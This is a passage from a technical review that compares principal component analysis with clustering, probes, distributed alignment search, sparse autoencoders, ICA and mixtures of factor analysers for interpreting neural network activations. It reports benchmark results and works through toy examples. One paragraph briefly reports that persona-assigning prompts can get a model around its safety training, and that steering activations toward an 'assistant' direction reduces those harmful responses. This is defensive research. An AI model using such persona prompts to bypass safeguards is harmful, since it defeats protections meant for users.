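K-means has a natural advantage on this index. Images near the centre of a cluster have similar activations, so they are likely to look alike. Images at one end of a principal component only have to share a high score on that component, and can differ in every other respect. The index also covers only one end of a direction. Since the sign of a component is arbitrary, the other end could have a quite different index value.

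In an experiment more directly relevant to PCA, Klindt and colleagues added the standardised activations of every pair of neurons in a layer and compared the index of each sum with that of the better neuron. Most sums scored lower, but a good fraction scored higher. Correlated neurons gained slightly more from being combined, yet some uncorrelated pairs also produced very coherent images. PCA combines neurons according to their covariance, but covariance seems to be a weak guide to which combinations make sense to people. The clearest neurons had the least to gain from being combined, so a component that mixes hundreds of neurons may obscure the ones that were already easy to understand.

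The K-means directions also beat the neurons in an untrained network. Photographs have enough structure that even random weights group them coherently. Training mainly changed what the images in a group had in common, from similar colours towards the same class. A direction that people find easy to interpret may therefore reflect the images more than anything the network has learned, so an untrained copy of the network is a useful control for components too.

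### Matching new photographs to a direction

Colin and colleagues ran the largest comparison with human participants, but it did not include PCA. They recruited 481 people for three online experiments, two on ResNet50 and one on VGG16. Their analysis used the 392 who passed checks on attention, practice and completion time. They report 16,835 responses, which is exactly 35 for each person recruited and so probably includes responses from the people they excluded.

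In each trial, the participant saw nine photographs on the right of the screen that strongly excited a neuron or direction, and nine contrasting photographs on the left. Two new photographs appeared in the middle, and the participant had to choose the one that shared the pattern on the right. This task comes closer to testing a label than the ordering task does, because the participant has to work out a pattern and apply it to new images. Each participant's trials covered either only neurons or only directions.

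Colin and colleagues tested 80 neurons per network, spread over 43 layers of ResNet50 and 11 of VGG16. To find a direction to match each neuron, they took the 300 photographs that excited the neuron most and applied non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) to the layer's activations on them:

A ≈ ZDᵀ, with no negative entries in Z or D

Each row of A is one activation vector, the columns of D are ten directions, and Z contains the amount of each direction in each vector. They kept the direction that was most often the strongest across the 300 photographs. They also used gradient times input to measure how much the directions mattered to the network. Directions and neurons were about equally important in ResNet50, and directions were slightly more important in VGG16.

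In the first experiment, people could sometimes answer without recognising the pattern. If the photographs on the left all showed monkeys and those on the right did not, they could just choose the new photograph without a monkey. To control for this in the other two experiments, Colin and colleagues looked for contrasting photographs from the same ImageNet classes as those on the right. When they could not find enough, they used broader categories, such as dogs in general instead of one breed. They dropped one neuron and its matching direction for lack of suitable photographs, and after looking through the trials they concluded that the control was only partly successful.

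| Experiment | Network | Control for subject matter | Correct with neurons | Correct with NMF directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | ResNet50 | No | 78.8% | 83.5% |
| II | ResNet50 | Yes | 76.2% | 85.1% |
| III | VGG16 | Yes | 77.1% | 81.5% |

Guessing would give 50%, and the 95% confidence intervals are about ±1.5 percentage points. The directions did better than the neurons in all three experiments. On ResNet50, their lead grew from 4.7 to 8.9 points with the control, so cues from the subject matter do not explain it. ResNet50 was easier to understand than VGG16 when people saw directions, but there was no clear difference when they saw neurons.

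With 80 neurons spread over so many layers, an accuracy for each layer would rest on very few examples. Colin and colleagues instead report how accuracy changed with depth. For directions, the correlation between accuracy and depth was 0.35 in ResNet50 and 0.38 in VGG16. For neurons, it was 0.09 and 0.24, and neither was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. They conclude that the advantage of directions grows with depth. The evidence for this is weaker than the separate correlations suggest, because the conclusion requires the correlations for directions and neurons to differ. In a rough test that treats directions and neurons as independent samples, the difference is not significant in either network.

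These experiments remove one objection to principal components. The neuron axes may be easier for people to understand than random ones, but some mixes of neurons are easier still, even in layers where a ReLU acts on each neuron. The results don't show that PCA finds such mixes. In the earlier example, NMF with two directions returns the two neuron axes, one for cats and one for cars, while PCA puts both animals and vehicles on each component. Colin and colleagues preferred NMF to sparse autoencoders partly because NMF cannot produce directions with negative entries, and activations after a ReLU are never negative. Principal components usually have many negative entries, so the same reasoning counts against them.

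The directions also came from photographs that activated one particular neuron. Ten directions fitted to 300 related photographs may be much easier to recognise than ten components fitted to all of ImageNet. Class-wise neural PCA is closer to this design because it analyses one class of photographs at a time, but nobody has tested its components in the same way.

Adding PCA to the experiment would require deciding which photographs to show on the left. For a neuron, these photographs lack the pattern, but a component's lowest-scoring images may have a strong pattern of their own, and a participant who recognised only that one could choose correctly by elimination. A fairer test would use photographs with scores near zero as the contrast and run separate trials for each end of the component.

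## Components compared with directions trained on labels

PCA uses no labels, so its components may not match the concepts people care about. Someone who already knows which concept to look for can use labelled examples to find a direction for it.

### Probes and mean differences

A linear probe predicts the label from a weighted sum of the neurons:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(wᵀa + b))

Here a is the activation vector, p is the predicted probability that the concept is present, and training fits w and b to the labels. A simpler method, the mean difference, requires no training. It is the average activation vector of the examples with the concept minus the average of those without it.

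Suppose a layer has two neurons. A concept adds (1, 0) to the activation vector if it is present and (−1, 0) if it is absent. An unrelated property, such as the length of a text, adds either (3, 3) or (−3, −3). Four inputs then look like this:

| Input | Concept | Activation vector | Score on first component | Projection on mean difference | Projection on probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Present | (4, 3) | 5.0 | 4 | 0.7 |
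| B | Present | (−2, −3) | −3.5 | −2 | 0.7 |
| C | Absent | (2, 3) | 3.5 | 2 | −0.7 |
| D | Absent | (−4, −3) | −5.0 | −4 | −0.7 |

The first component explains 97% of the variance and mostly follows the unrelated property. No cutoff on this component separates A and B from C and D. A probe finds the direction (0.71, −0.71), which explains less than 3% of the variance. The unrelated property cancels out along this direction, so the probe classifies every example correctly.

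The mean difference is (2, 0). No cutoff along it separates the two groups either, but it is a better direction than the probe's for changing the concept. Adding (2, 0) to C gives exactly A. Moving C along the probe's direction until the probe's output matches its output for A leads to (3, 2) and also weakens the unrelated property.

Barez and colleagues point out that methods that rely on labels, such as probes, cannot discover unknown features. To find the bird feeder with a probe, Neuhaus and colleagues would have had to suspect feeders in advance and label photographs of them.

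An accurate probe also does not show that the network uses the information. In the example, if the next layer used only the second neuron, it would treat A and C identically, even though the probe could distinguish them.

### Training a direction on its effects

Distributed alignment search (DAS) chooses directions by the effects of changing them. In *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023) start with a hypothesis about the steps a network follows, written as a small causal model with named variables. They take two inputs, a base and a source, and work out what the output should be if one variable took its value from the source and everything else came from the base.

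They then do the same in the network. An interchange intervention copies part of the source's activation vector into the base's vector and runs the remaining layers. For a subspace, the new vector is

a′ = a_base + QQᵀ(a_source − a_base)

where the columns of Q are perpendicular unit vectors that span the subspace. DAS uses gradient descent to find the Q for which the outputs best match the predictions. The score, called interchange intervention accuracy, is the share of input pairs for which they match.

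Geiger and colleagues illustrate this with a network that decides whether two statements are both true. Each input is 1 for true or 0 for false, and the two neurons hold the inputs rotated by 20 degrees:

h₁ = 0.94x₁ − 0.34x₂

h₂ = 0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂

The output is h₁ + h₂ − 1.8, and a positive value means "both true". The base is (0, 1) and the source is (1, 1). Copying the first statement's value from the source into the base should change the answer to "both true". But copying h₁ alone gives 0.60 + 0.94 − 1.8 = −0.26, which is still negative. If we undo the rotation, copy the first coordinate and rotate back, the output is 0.08, which is positive, as the hypothesis predicts.

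PCA cannot find this rotation if the four combinations of true and false are equally common, because the variance is then the same in every direction.

In a larger experiment, a network received two pairs of objects and had to detect when the objects matched in both pairs or in neither. DAS found a subspace for each of the two comparisons, with 100% accuracy. It also reached 100% on a language model that judged whether one word implies another, as "dog" implies "mammal". But that subspace could be split into representations of the two words. A perfect score therefore does not prove that the network stores the hypothesised variable as a single unit.

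The original method also requires a manual search for the number of dimensions. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) describes a version that learns the number during training. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes DAS as having a separate subspace for activity that does not affect the behaviour under study. A high-variance component that the network does not use would belong in that subspace.

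### Components, neurons and DAS on the same tasks

*MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, uses interchange interventions to compare DAS with neurons, principal components and features from sparse autoencoders (SAEs). Two of its tasks for language models use multiple-choice questions. MCQA asks for an object's colour, which the prompt states, and ARC (Easy) contains school science questions. The hypothesis for both tasks is that the model first works out the position of the correct answer and then looks up its letter.

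In some source questions, the correct answer has both a different position and a different letter than in the base question. For example, the correct answer might be fourth in the base question, with the letter D, and second in the source question, with the letter X. Copying the position should make the model choose the base question's second answer, B, while copying the letter should make it answer X.

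DAS learns its own directions. For neurons, components and SAE features, the researchers train a mask with a number mⱼ between 0 and 1 for each unit:

new value = (1 − mⱼ) × base value + mⱼ × source value

Training adjusts the mask until the model's outputs match the predictions, while its values move towards 0 or 1. Every method in the comparison therefore uses supervision. A mask can also select a component that explains very little variance, so the comparison tests principal components as a set of axes rather than just the few that explain the most variance.

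Most of the "neurons" here are coordinates of the vector passed between a transformer's layers, where no ReLU or similar step makes the individual coordinates special.

The table gives the interchange intervention accuracy in per cent, averaged over layers. The last column shows the accuracy from copying the whole vector. In RAVEL, a task about cities, a method must change one attribute of a city, such as its continent, without changing the others.

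| Task and variable | Model | DAS | Neurons | Components | SAE features | Whole vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC (Easy), letter | Gemma-2 | 88 | 82 | 78 | 70 | 63 |
| ARC (Easy), position | Gemma-2 | 76 | 63 | 64 | 54 | 43 |
| ARC (Easy), letter | Llama-3.1 | 88 | 85 | 84 | 74 | 68 |
| ARC (Easy), position | Llama-3.1 | 74 | 69 | 72 | 55 | 47 |
| MCQA, letter | Gemma-2 | 95 | 84 | 57 | 73 | 61 |
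| MCQA, position | Gemma-2 | 77 | 63 | 52 | 51 | 44 |
| MCQA, letter | Llama-3.1 | 94 | 86 | 65 | 80 | 77 |
| MCQA, position | Llama-3.1 | 77 | 66 | 53 | 58 | 46 |
| MCQA, letter | Qwen-2.5 | 86 | 46 | 22 | – | 35 |
| MCQA, position | Qwen-2.5 | 78 | 60 | 54 | – | 49 |
| Addition, carried digit | Gemma-2 | 31 | 33 | 32 | 32 | 29 |
| Addition, carried digit | Llama-3.1 | 54 | 47 | 37 | 38 | 35 |
| RAVEL, continent | Gemma-2 | 75 | 66 | 63 | 64 | 48 |
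| RAVEL, country | Gemma-2 | 57 | 53 | 47 | 49 | 49 |
| RAVEL, language | Gemma-2 | 62 | 54 | 50 | 53 | 45 |
| RAVEL, continent | Llama-3.1 | 75 | 68 | 62 | 64 | 53 |
| RAVEL, country | Llama-3.1 | 58 | 53 | 48 | 50 | 47 |
| RAVEL, language | Llama-3.1 | 63 | 58 | 53 | 55 | 47 |

DAS did best in every row but one, as expected, since it is the only method that trains the directions themselves to do well on the test. Its lead over neurons shows that these layers contain better directions than the neuron axes, but PCA generally did not find them. Components beat neurons only for the position of the answer in ARC, by 1 and 3 points, and were 3 to 6 points behind them on RAVEL.

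In another task, GPT-2 had to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to". The score is an error, so lower is better. Components and neurons scored almost the same, with 2.24 and 2.22 for the position of the repeated name and 2.33 and 2.35 for the name itself.

Components did very badly on MCQA, which the researchers attribute to its having only about 100 training examples. With so few examples, the components probably covered only part of the activation space. If they had covered all of it, a mask could have selected every component and matched the whole vector's result. For the answer's letter, components scored below the whole vector in all three models.

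The low scores on addition may have another cause. The researchers assumed that the models carry a one when the last digits add up to ten or more, but they suggest that the models may not have a variable for this carry.

The researchers also report each method's score at its best single layer, but these scores provide little information about the answer's letter. Copying the whole vector from the last layer at the last token always works, because that vector determines the output.

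The paper concludes that neither components nor SAE features generally improve on neurons. It also ranks SAE features as the worst option apart from copying the whole vector, except on MCQA. Its table does not quite support that ranking, because components scored 1 to 3 points lower than SAE features in all six RAVEL rows.

Later in 2025, the benchmark became the basis of a public competition. Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025) report in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* that only one team entered the part on causal variables. The team submitted two variants of DAS that add nonlinear steps, and nobody entered a new method based on PCA. On RAVEL with Llama-3.1, the simpler variant raised the average for continent from 75 to 84, for country from 58 to 70, and for language from 63 to 72. It did not improve on DAS for addition. Arad and colleagues warn that such flexible methods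 may find variables that the model does not have. The leaderboard remained open to new entries after the competition.

### Detecting and steering 500 concepts

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested directions for 500 concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, in two sizes of Gemma-2. Each concept had 144 training texts, half of which contained the concept. The detection test measures how well a direction's scores separate new texts with the concept from those without it. Some of the texts without it are deliberately difficult because they use a related word in a different sense.

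In the steering test, the researchers add a multiple of the direction to the activations while the model follows an unrelated instruction. Another language model rates the response from 0 to 2 on each of three criteria: whether it includes the concept, whether it follows the instruction and whether it is fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so it is zero if any rating is zero.

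| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean difference | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| ReFT-r1, trained for both tests | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| SAE feature chosen with labels | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| First component of differences between random pairs | 0.712 | 0.127 |
| SAE feature chosen by its description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| First component of texts with the concept | 0.652 | 0.105 |

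The first component was far worse than the probe and the mean difference at detection, and ranked near the bottom at steering. Wu and colleagues nevertheless call its better-than-chance detection impressive for a method that uses no labels. The probe was among the best at detection but steered no better than the component. One possible reason, illustrated by the two-neuron example, is that a probe's direction suppresses unrelated variation, so it may differ from the direction in which the concept moves the activations.

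The test puts PCA at a disadvantage in several ways. For example, Wu and colleagues computed the component only from texts that contained the concept, after subtracting the mean activation of those texts. This keeps the differences among those texts but removes what distinguishes them from other texts. However, using all the texts made no significant difference.

They also tried only one component per concept. Using labels to choose the SAE feature raised detection from 0.695 to 0.917, but they did not use labels to choose among components. In the two-neuron example, the second component separates the labels perfectly. Massive activations may also have contributed, since Delisle and Tan found that these can dominate the first component in Gemma-2-2B.

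A high detection score is also weak evidence about the model's internal concepts. A classifier that only counted the words in each text scored 0.914 without using the model's activations.

Choosing and tuning directions more carefully can change the results. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) matched SAE features with the tags that people had given to posts on the question-and-answer network Stack Exchange. It kept the 50 best matches and tuned the steering strength separately for each. These features steered nearly as well as LoRA, a common fine-tuning method that had scored 0.615 in AxBench, but still worse than prompting. Keeping only the best matches makes the task easier than AxBench, which requires a direction for every concept on its list. A similar procedure might improve the results for components.

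Barez and colleagues cite both benchmarks and conclude that PCA generally performs worse than simple supervised methods. The evidence supports this for concepts that people can label in advance. It is less informative about exploratory work, where people search through many components for something they had not thought to label.

### Choosing the data instead of labelling it

PCA can also find a concept in data chosen so that little else varies. *Representation Engineering* (2023) introduced linear artificial tomography (LAT), which works this way. To find a direction for honesty, for example, the researchers give a language model the same statement twice, once with an instruction to be honest and once with an instruction to be dishonest. They record the two activation vectors, subtract one from the other, and run PCA on the differences from many such pairs. The first component is the honesty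 direction, called the "reading vector".

The sign of every other difference is flipped before PCA. In the two-neuron example, A and C differ only in the concept, as do B and D, and both differences are (2, 0). Without the flip, centring would turn both into zero, leaving PCA nothing to find. With one sign flipped, the differences are (2, 0) and (−2, 0), and the first component is (1, 0). This is also the direction of the mean of the original differences, so PCA and the mean difference give nearly the same result when the pairs are well matched.

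Badly matched pairs lose this advantage. For example, the difference between A and D, (8, 6), comes mostly from the unrelated property. The AxBench version of LAT pairs texts at random, and many of its pairs do not differ in the concept. This may explain why it did only slightly better than ordinary PCA in AxBench. *Representation Engineering* reports that pairing can help when the two inputs are similar in everything except the concept.

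The two instructions already specify what should differ, much as labels would, although the paper calls the procedure unsupervised. The researchers also used a few labelled examples to choose the sign and the best layer.

They tested a direction for truthfulness on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. They found it by asking the model to consider how truthful various answers were, with three different sets of examples. The table shows the percentage of questions for which each method picked the correct answer:

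| Model | Most probable answer | Model's own rating of truthfulness | Reading vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-Chat 7B | 31.0 | 32.2 | 55.0 to 58.9 |
| LLaMA-2-Chat 13B | 35.9 | 50.3 | 49.6 to 54.2 |
| LLaMA-2-Chat 70B | 29.9 | 59.2 | 65.9 to 69.8 |

The gains are large, except over the 13B model's own ratings. Steering worked less well. Adding a reading vector for honesty to the activations raised the standard score from 31.0% to 34.1% in the 7B model and from 35.9% to 42.4% in the 13B model. Computing a new difference between contrasting prompts for each question raised the scores to 47.9% and 54.0%, but took more than three times as much computation. For a related concept, how desirable a situation is, PCA, K-means and the mean difference all gave consistently good directions.

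*The Assistant Axis* uses averages over chosen personas instead of matched pairs. The researchers had each model answer 240 questions in each of 275 roles and kept only the responses that expressed the role. Because every role had the same questions, the role averages differed little in subject matter.

On the first component, fantastical characters such as ghosts and bards were at one end and evaluators, reviewers and consultants at the other. The model's default persona, the helpful assistant, was near the evaluators' end, 3% of the range from the edge. On the next nine components, it was between 27% and 50% of the range from the nearest edge. Roles' positions on the first component were nearly the same in all three models, with correlations above 0.92, but the third component in Gemma had almost nothing in common with the third in the other two models.

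PCA separated the roles by how much they resembled the assistant, although the researchers had not labelled them this way. They then measured this distinction more directly by subtracting the average role vector from the default persona's average. In the middle layer, the cosine between this mean difference and the first component was above 0.71 in every model, so the two directions were less than about 45 degrees apart. This is close for a space with thousands of dimensions, where two random directions are almost perpendicular.

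Both directions controlled the models equally well. In one experiment, the researchers used the mean difference to stop activations from moving too far from the assistant's end. This reduced harmful responses by nearly 60% on prompts that assign the model a persona to get around its safety training, without lowering its overall performance on four tests of ability. They recommend the mean difference for other models, because the first component may not capture the same distinction in them.

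## Components compared with sparse dictionaries and independent components

Probes and mean differences work only for concepts that someone has already named. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) and independent component analysis (ICA) need no labels, so they are direct alternatives to PCA for exploring what a layer represents.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE has an encoder, which turns an activation vector x into a list c of feature strengths, and a decoder, which adds up the features' directions in those amounts. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, used one of the simplest designs:

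c = ReLU(Mx + b)

x̂ = Mᵀc

Each row of the matrix M is the direction of one feature and has length 1. The entries of the bias b are negative in practice, so a feature is active only if the vector reaches far enough along its direction. Gradient descent adjusts M and b to make this loss as small as possible on average:

‖x − x̂‖² + α(c₁ + c₂ + …)

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalises activity, which keeps most features at zero, and α sets the balance between them. The directions must have a fixed length. Otherwise the network could shrink the penalty by making the directions longer and the strengths smaller, without using fewer features.

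The penalty also makes the SAE's active features slightly too weak. If a vector lies exactly one unit along a feature, the loss at strength c is (1 − c)² + αc, which is smallest at c = 1 − α/2. Some later designs instead limit the number of active features directly. BatchTopK, for example, keeps only the strongest activations in each batch of inputs and sets the rest to zero.

| | PCA | ICA | SAE |
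|---|---|---|---|
| Number of directions | At most one per neuron | At most one per neuron | Chosen in advance, often several times the number of neurons |
| Right angles | Always | Only after rescaling the data | Not required |
| Directions active on one input | Nearly all | Nearly all | A few |
| Signs | Scores can be negative | Scores can be negative | Strengths cannot be negative |
| Computation | One matrix decomposition | Repeated steps that may not converge | Gradient descent on millions or billions of vectors |
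| Second run on the same data | Same directions, apart from signs and ties | May depend on the starting point | May give many different directions |
| Reconstruction | Exact with all components | Exact with a full set of directions | Approximate |

### Three features in a plane

Suppose a layer with two neurons represents three features, whose directions are 120 degrees apart. Exactly one feature is active on each input, always at strength 1, and all three are equally common. The table shows how PCA and an SAE describe the three possible activation vectors:

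| Active feature | Activation vector | Scores on one possible pair of components | Projections on the three features | SAE strengths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 1, 0 | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 2 | (−0.5, 0.87) | −0.5, 0.87 | −0.5, 1, −0.5 | 0, 1, 0 |
| 3 | (−0.5, −0.87) | −0.5, −0.87 | −0.5, −0.5, 1 | 0, 0, 1 |

The mean is zero, each neuron has a variance of 0.5, and their covariance is zero. The variance is therefore 0.5 in every direction, so PCA does not determine a unique pair of axes. The table lists the neuron axes, but any other perpendicular pair would be equally valid. Both components together reconstruct every vector exactly, but no choice of axes gives each feature its own component.

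An SAE with the three feature directions and a bias of zero reconstructs each input exactly. Its ReLU removes the negative projections, leaving one active feature per input.

This works because the features never occur together. If features 1 and 2 were both active, the vector would be (0.5, 0.87) and its projection on each would be 0.5, so the encoder would give both features half their true strength. The reconstruction would then be half as long as the vector. PCA would still reconstruct the vector perfectly.

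ICA cannot separate the three features either, since it finds at most two directions in a plane.

### What ICA adds to PCA

ICA usually begins with PCA. It then divides the scores on each component by their standard deviation, so that the variance is 1 in every direction, and looks for the rotation of the axes whose scores are furthest from a bell curve. The idea is that a meaningful direction often responds to only a few inputs, so most of its scores are close together and a few are very large. The scores on a mixture of many independent features tend towards a bell curve.

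For example, suppose two independent features lie along the two neuron axes, and each is present at strength 1 in 10% of the inputs. The variance is 0.09 in every direction, so PCA again cannot identify the feature directions. Excess kurtosis measures how heavy a distribution's tails are and is zero for a bell curve. Here it is 5.1 along each feature and only 2.6 halfway between them, so ICA can find the features.

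In the artificial filter layer of Dey and colleagues, PCA missed the angle of the stripes, while ICA found it along with frequency and phase. PCA may have missed the angle because its components must be at right angles to each other, and also because of ties in variance. If the filters covered all angles evenly, many directions could have similar variances, and PCA would not favor axes that follow the angle.

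Non-negative matrix factorisation and locally linear embedding revealed none of the three attributes. In the first two layers of InceptionV1, 16 ICA directions were enough to find all seven attributes on the researchers' list. PCA missed the contrast between green and red in both layers and the frequency of edges in the first.

### The first comparison in a language model

Cunningham and colleagues compared SAE features with principal components, ICA directions, neurons and random directions in Pythia-70M, a small language model. They automatically scored 150 directions per method. GPT-4 read five pieces of text that strongly activated a direction and wrote a description of that direction. GPT-3.5 then used the description to predict the activation at each token of ten other pieces of text, five with high activations and five chosen at random. The score was the correlation between the predicted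 and actual activations.

SAE features scored far higher than all the alternatives in the early layers. ICA was the best of the alternatives, even though it was fitted on only about 4 million activation vectors. It roughly matched the SAE in layer 4, and in the final layer the SAE had almost no advantage. The neurons, which here were coordinates of the vector passed between layers, were no easier to describe than random directions.

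Even SAE features often scored low. The first five in one layer scored 0.33, −0.11, 0.55, 0.57 and 0.19. The feature that scored 0.55 responded to the letter W and words beginning with it.

An SAE feature is inactive on most tokens, while a principal component is active to some degree on nearly all of them, which could make the component harder to predict. To test whether this explained the gap, Cunningham and colleagues let only K components be active for any one vector, where K was the average number of active features in an SAE of the same size. They did the same for ICA. The difference in sparsity explained at most a small fraction of the gap.

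SAEs with fewer features than the layer has neurons scored about as well as larger ones, so having more directions doesn't explain the SAEs' higher ratings either. Although SAEs can in principle list features in superposition, their higher ratings here seem to come mainly from choosing directions that are rarely active. A feature's variance did not predict how easy it was to describe, as the correlation between variance and score was 0.02.

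Cunningham and colleagues also tested how changing activations along SAE features and principal components affected the output of Pythia-410M. They gave the model sentences about two people in which it had to name the person who received something. They swapped one name and copied activations from the new sentence into the original, one direction at a time, to bring the predictions closer to those for the new sentence. SAE features needed fewer and smaller changes than principal components to get equally close. An SAE trained without the activity penalty lacked this advantage. However, sparser SAEs left a larger gap even at their best, because their reconstructions lost more information.

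### Facts in larger models

Chen, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *The Knowledge Microscope*, ran a similar comparison on Gemma 2 models with 2 billion and 9 billion parameters. They used SAEs from Google's published Gemma Scope collection and prompts to be completed with a fact, such as the official language of a republic. They removed the most active directions and measured the relative drop in the probability of the correct answer. They also rated the directions automatically, much as Cunningham and colleagues had.

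In the larger model, removing SAE features reduced the probability by about 78%, and the features had an average rating of about 0.64. ICA came second again. The SAE's figures were about 1.3 times and twice as high, which puts ICA at roughly 60% and 0.32. The next table gives the SAE's lead over PCA and ICA in standard deviations:

| Model | Comparison | Fall in probability | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
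| Gemma 2 2B | SAE over PCA | 0.70 | 1.29 |
| Gemma 2 2B | SAE over ICA | 0.38 | 0.71 |
| Gemma 2 9B | SAE over PCA | 0.99 | 1.27 |
| Gemma 2 9B | SAE over ICA | 0.63 | 0.85 |

The fall in probability likely overstates the effect of the SAE features. Chen and colleagues compared the original model with one that ran on an SAE reconstruction with some features removed, so the measured effect included the SAE's ordinary reconstruction error. Using a complete reconstruction as the baseline would have avoided this. The number of removed directions also varied, because they removed every direction whose activation was more than 30% of the highest activation.

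The ratings do not have these problems and are better evidence that SAE features are easier to describe than principal components. The ICA results are less certain because the paper lists four times as many ICA directions as the layer has neurons, more than standard ICA can produce.

### ICA Lens and SAEBench

Liu and Han tested ICA more thoroughly on GPT-2 Small, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 3.5 2B Base. ICA failed to converge on some layers because a few directions kept changing, so they accepted a layer if 95% of its directions had settled. If fewer had settled, they halved the number of directions and tried again.

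They then ran SAEBench, a set of tests designed for SAEs. Its sparse probing test measures how much a few directions reveal about a text, such as whether a news article belongs to the category "World". The test averages each article's activations over all tokens. It ranks the directions by how much these averages differ between articles inside and outside the category, then trains a linear probe on the top k. Better directions let the probe classify new articles accurately with a smaller k.

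A probe can use the two ends of a component separately, because Liu and Han split each score s into two numbers that are never negative:

s⁺ = max(s, 0) and s⁻ = max(−s, 0)

ICA beat PCA in all three models when results were averaged over eight datasets and two layers per model. It was also competitive with the public SAEs, although the one for Gemma had about 16,000 features and ICA can find at most 2,304 directions in that model. In one layer of Gemma, ICA also beat several smaller SAEs, so not every sparse dictionary would match the large SAE's results.

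This test is fairer to PCA than AxBench, which tried only one component per concept. It uses the labels to select the most useful components, however little variance they explain, and PCA still does worse. With a full set of directions, PCA and ICA contain the same information, so the difference in performance comes from how they divide it among those directions. ICA seems to concentrate the information relevant to a category in fewer directions.

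Another SAEBench test removes the directions most closely associated with a category and measures the effect on probes for that category and for others. ICA did better than the SAEs when the test removed a small or moderate number of directions, but the SAEs matched or overtook it when the test removed more. Liu and Han did not include PCA in this test, and they warn that the test's results can depend heavily on the settings.

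To check whether people could make sense of the directions, annotators also examined 50 random ICA directions from each model. They found a label for 142 of the 150, with high confidence for 127. A second expert tested those 127 labels on new prompts and found full support for 121 and partial support for the other six. The labels included the word "after", video-game talk and the full stop at the end of a reference title. There was no similar check of principal components or SAE features, so the results show that ICA directions are usable but not that they are easier to understand than the other two.

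Because ICA searches for directions with heavy-tailed distributions, it may favour single words over broader topics. Directions with higher kurtosis tended to need less preceding text to become active, with rank correlations of −0.41 to −0.50. Still, one direction in GPT-2 stayed active across "bank", "deposit", "check", "withdraw" and "cash", whereas SAE features on the same sentence mostly peaked at one token or a short span.

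### Separate directions for each region

PCA, ICA and SAEs all use one set of directions for the whole activation space. Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, instead divide the space into regions and give each one its own directions. Their method, a mixture of factor analysers (MFA), describes an activation vector in region k as

x = μₖ + Wₖz + noise

where μₖ is the centre of the region, the columns of Wₖ are its local directions and z contains the vector's coordinates along them. This is similar to running PCA separately in each region, except that the method learns the regions and directions together and allows each neuron its own amount of noise.

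Shafran and colleagues trained MFAs with 1,000, 8,000 and 32,000 regions on 100 million activation vectors from Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. Each region had ten local directions. One region in Llama contained film and book genres, and its local directions separated fantasy, television series and detective stories.

They also tested the method on MIB's tasks about cities and multiple-choice questions. The scores for the other methods come from MIB and are higher than its averages over layers, so they are probably from each method's best layer.

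| Model and variable | Neurons | Components | SAE features | MFA | DAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2, continent | 69.7 | 70.0 | 71.7 | 85.7 | 84.2 |
| Gemma-2, language | 58.0 | 56.0 | 58.9 | 64.0 | 69.7 |
| Gemma-2, country | 65.0 | 53.0 | 56.1 | 60.0 | 67.7 |
| Gemma-2, answer position | 82.1 | 77.9 | 64.9 | 80.2 | 92.0 |
| Llama-3.1, continent | 78.1 | 74.0 | 70.6 | 81.6 | 81.1 |
| Llama-3.1, language | 63.1 | 57.0 | 56.8 | 67.3 | 69.1 |
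| Llama-3.1, country | 60.4 | 54.0 | 57.6 | 62.8 | 64.1 |
| Llama-3.1, answer position | 75.0 | 74.3 | 65.6 | 70.5 | 91.7 |

MFA scored higher than principal components in seven of the eight rows, usually by 7 points or more. Components scored higher than SAE features in four rows, with the largest lead for the position of the correct answer in a multiple-choice question (13 points in Gemma and 9 in Llama). So SAE features can be easier to describe than components but worse for changing a particular variable. Part of the reason may be that the components and the MFA were fitted to the benchmark's own examples, while the SAEs were trained on general text.

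A further test on Gemma used only the centres of the regions, without the local directions. The scores for continent, language and country hardly changed, but the score for the answer's position fell from 80 to 39. Facts about a city therefore seem to be reflected mainly in which region a vector lies in, while the answer's position depends on variation within a region.

Shafran and colleagues also report that interpretable parts made up 96% of an MFA's description of a vector and 29% of an SAE's. These figures are hard to compare because the criteria differed. An SAE feature counted as interpretable if its published description matched the text, so a good feature could fail if its description was poor. For an MFA, annotators judged whether similar vectors in the same region shared a concept.

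### One component and two features in a neutrino model

*Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (Bonnet-Guerrini, Ioannou-Nikolaides et al., 2026) compared PCA with an SAE on PolarBERT, a network that works out the direction of neutrinos from flashes of light in IceCube, a detector in the Antarctic ice. PolarBERT summarises each event in a vector of 256 numbers. The SAE, trained on about 750,000 events, had 1,024 features, of which 16 were active per event on average.

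Some light pulses carry an "auxiliary" flag, which marks them as not fully digitised and more likely to be noise. One SAE feature detected clean events, which are bright and have few auxiliary pulses, with an AUC of 0.91. Another detected events dominated by auxiliary pulses, with an AUC of 0.84. PCA combined both properties in its tenth component.

That may not be a fault of PCA, because clean events are by definition those with few auxiliary pulses, so the two properties are largely opposite ends of one scale. Splitting the component's scores at zero, as Liu and Han do, might also have separated them. The SAE's results also suggest a scale, because as the share of auxiliary pulses rose, the average activation of 194 features fell steadily and that of 135 others increased. Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues describe this as a continuous axis spread over many sparse features. A single component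 may describe such an axis more simply.

The network also did not appear to use the two features to find a neutrino's direction. Removing the feature for bright, clean events changed the error by 0.034 degrees, about as much as removing unrelated features did. Replacing the whole vector with its average changed the predicted direction by about 56 degrees.

### The cost and instability of dictionaries

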